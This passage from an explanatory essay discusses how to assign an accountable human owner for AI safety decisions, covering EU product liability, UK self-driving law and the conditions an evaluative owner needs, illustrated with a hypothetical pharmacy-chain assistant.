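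In the later paper, Ryan and colleagues propose a way to check this before anyone gets hurt. Engineers draw a diagram of who does which task, and with what information. They then mark how each task or piece of information might fail, using words such as "late" or "insufficient", and trace who would have to cope with the failure. In the Tempe diagram, failures in Uber's risk assessment and software add to the burden on the driver. The researchers have applied the method to one past accident and one hypothetical set of problems with the diabetes tool. It is a promising way to find a crumple zone, but nobody has shown that it prevents one.

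They also distinguish being answerable for a decision from being to blame for it. A person is answerable if it is reasonable to ask them to justify the decision, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. This distinction matters for safety judgments because accepting a risk above zero means expecting some harm. If the chief pharmacist accepts 20 harmful answers a month for good reasons and one of them injures a customer, the injury doesn't show that she decided badly. Dismissing her for it would teach the next owner to refuse everything or to avoid counting harmful answers.

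Under UK law, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how an authorised vehicle drives while it is driving itself. This protection would not have covered someone in Vasquez's position, who was supervising a test of a vehicle that the government had not judged safe to drive itself.

### Liability as another way to create an owner

A legislature can also make certain companies pay for harm without naming who decides whether a system is safe enough. In theory, each company then has a reason to appoint someone to judge the risk before it has to pay. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach. It replaces a 1985 law on 9 December 2026 and applies to products placed on the market after that date. Each member state writes the rules into its own law.

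The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Several companies can be liable:

- **The manufacturer** is liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. This can include defects that arise after sale from software updates, or from the lack of them, as long as they are within the manufacturer's control.
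- **A component maker** is liable if a defect in its component made the whole product defective. An AI developer whose model is part of another company's product could fall into this group. It escapes liability if the fault lay in the product's design or in the instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it.
- **A company that substantially modifies a product**, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. It can escape liability if the defect is in a part that its modification did not affect.

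If more than one company is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then argue over how to split the cost. They can't exclude their liability to the injured person by contract, including through a disclaimer in a software licence. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a company that builds on it could have no supplier to share the cost with.

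The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. In technically complex cases, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove.

If the pharmacy chain built its assistant on a developer's model and offered it in the EU, the chain would probably count as the manufacturer and the developer as a component maker. A customer injured by a wrong dose could sue either company. The chain might argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product, and a court would have to decide whether the wrong answer was a fault in the software.

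A liability rule determines who pays for harm, not whether a system should be released. Courts act only after harm and only if somebody sues. They would consider whether the assistant was defective when it injured a particular customer, not whether its benefits justify 20 harmful answers a month. The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but not a job applicant's rejection by faulty hiring software. Because several companies can be liable for the same harm, each may also hope that another will pay. The law can therefore make several companies liable without making any one of them responsible for the release decision.

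Even a company that calculates its liability correctly may accept too much risk. Suppose that one in 20 of the assistant's harmful answers causes an injury, which makes one injury a month, and that each does €20,000 worth of harm. A second filter would prevent all of them for €5,000 a month, so it is clearly worth buying. But if only one injured customer in ten realises that the assistant was at fault and claims, the chain will pay an average of €2,000 a month. It would save €3,000 a month by leaving the filter out. (These numbers are invented.)

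Liability is still useful alongside an evaluative owner. It gives the chain's directors a reason to listen to the chief pharmacist, and the prospect of a court order gives her a reason to keep good records. It also provides compensation, which a signature cannot, when a careful decision turns out badly.

### What the owner needs

The regimes and the crash suggest five conditions for an evaluative owner. No controlled trial supports them, but each addresses a failure that has happened.

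The owner first needs the authority to stop the system. No new version of the pharmacy's assistant should go live until the chief pharmacist signs, and she should be able to switch off the current version without asking anyone. If the chief executive can overrule her, the chief executive is the real owner and should sign instead, with the chief pharmacist's advice attached. The chief pharmacist should also have to consider what happens if she refuses. A refusal would send the assistant's customers to the telephone line, which does worse, just as a QP's refusal can leave patients without a medicine.

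The pharmacist's authority is of little use without evidence. A QP can see the whole supply chain, but the pharmacist can see only what the pharmacy chain's contracts allow. Those contracts would need to give her the developer's test results on questions about medicines, a list of known faults and notice of any change to the model. As in the QP's system of partial signatures, she could ask a named person at the developer to confirm in writing what the company did and did not test. If the developer refuses, she has to treat the missing evidence as a reason for caution, or limit the assistant to questions for which the pharmacy chain's own tests are enough.

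The owner should write down her reasons before release, while she doesn't know the outcome. A useful record would state how many harmful answers she expects, why she accepts that number, which alternatives she rejected, and the strongest argument against her decision. A later reviewer could then tell a bad decision from bad luck. The register of batch certificates shows who certified what, but a certificate with standard wording would not be enough here, because no regulator has already weighed the assistant's benefits and risks.

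Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Thompson's conflict between independence and knowledge applies to the pharmacist, who understands the business because she works for it. Many QPs are employees too, but the QP regime gives them duties to the regulator as well as to their employer, and a professional body to turn to. The chain could do something similar by keeping her pay separate from the assistant's sales, giving her direct access to the board and protecting her from dismissal for a refusal. These protections would make it easier for her to say no, though still harder than for someone the chain didn't employ.

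The decision must also expire when the system changes, because monthly figures would reveal any added harm only after it had happened. Suppose the chain can count every harmful answer and the pharmacist reviews her decision whenever a month's total passes 30. If the true average is 20 a month, chance alone would trigger a needless review about once every six years. If a new filter setting doubled the average to 40, the first month's total would pass 30 about 94% of the time, but by the end of that month about 40 harmful answers would have reached customers. A decision before the change could have prevented the extra 20.

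Changes in any layer can make her earlier decision out of date:

| Layer | Example of a change | What the chief pharmacist should do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It replaces the model with a newer version | Keep the old version until she has seen tests of the new one |
| Integrator | It lets the assistant change prescriptions as well as answer questions | Treat the assistant as a new system |
| Policy engine | The technical team wants a higher threshold for the filter | Decide before the change, unless the setting is within a range she has already approved |
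| Auditor | It withdraws a finding or narrows what it tested | Check whether her reasons relied on that finding |
| Regulator | It sets a limit of five harmful answers a month | Switch the assistant off until it can meet the limit |

A rule like this could require too many signatures. If the developer adjusted its model every week, the pharmacist might start approving changes without reading the evidence, as the Nimrod project team did. She could sign less often by approving ranges of settings in advance and letting trained staff confirm that routine changes fall within them, much as a QP delegates the checks but still signs the certificate. The chain would also need the developer to agree not to change the model without notice, because otherwise the system could change after she signed for it without her knowing.
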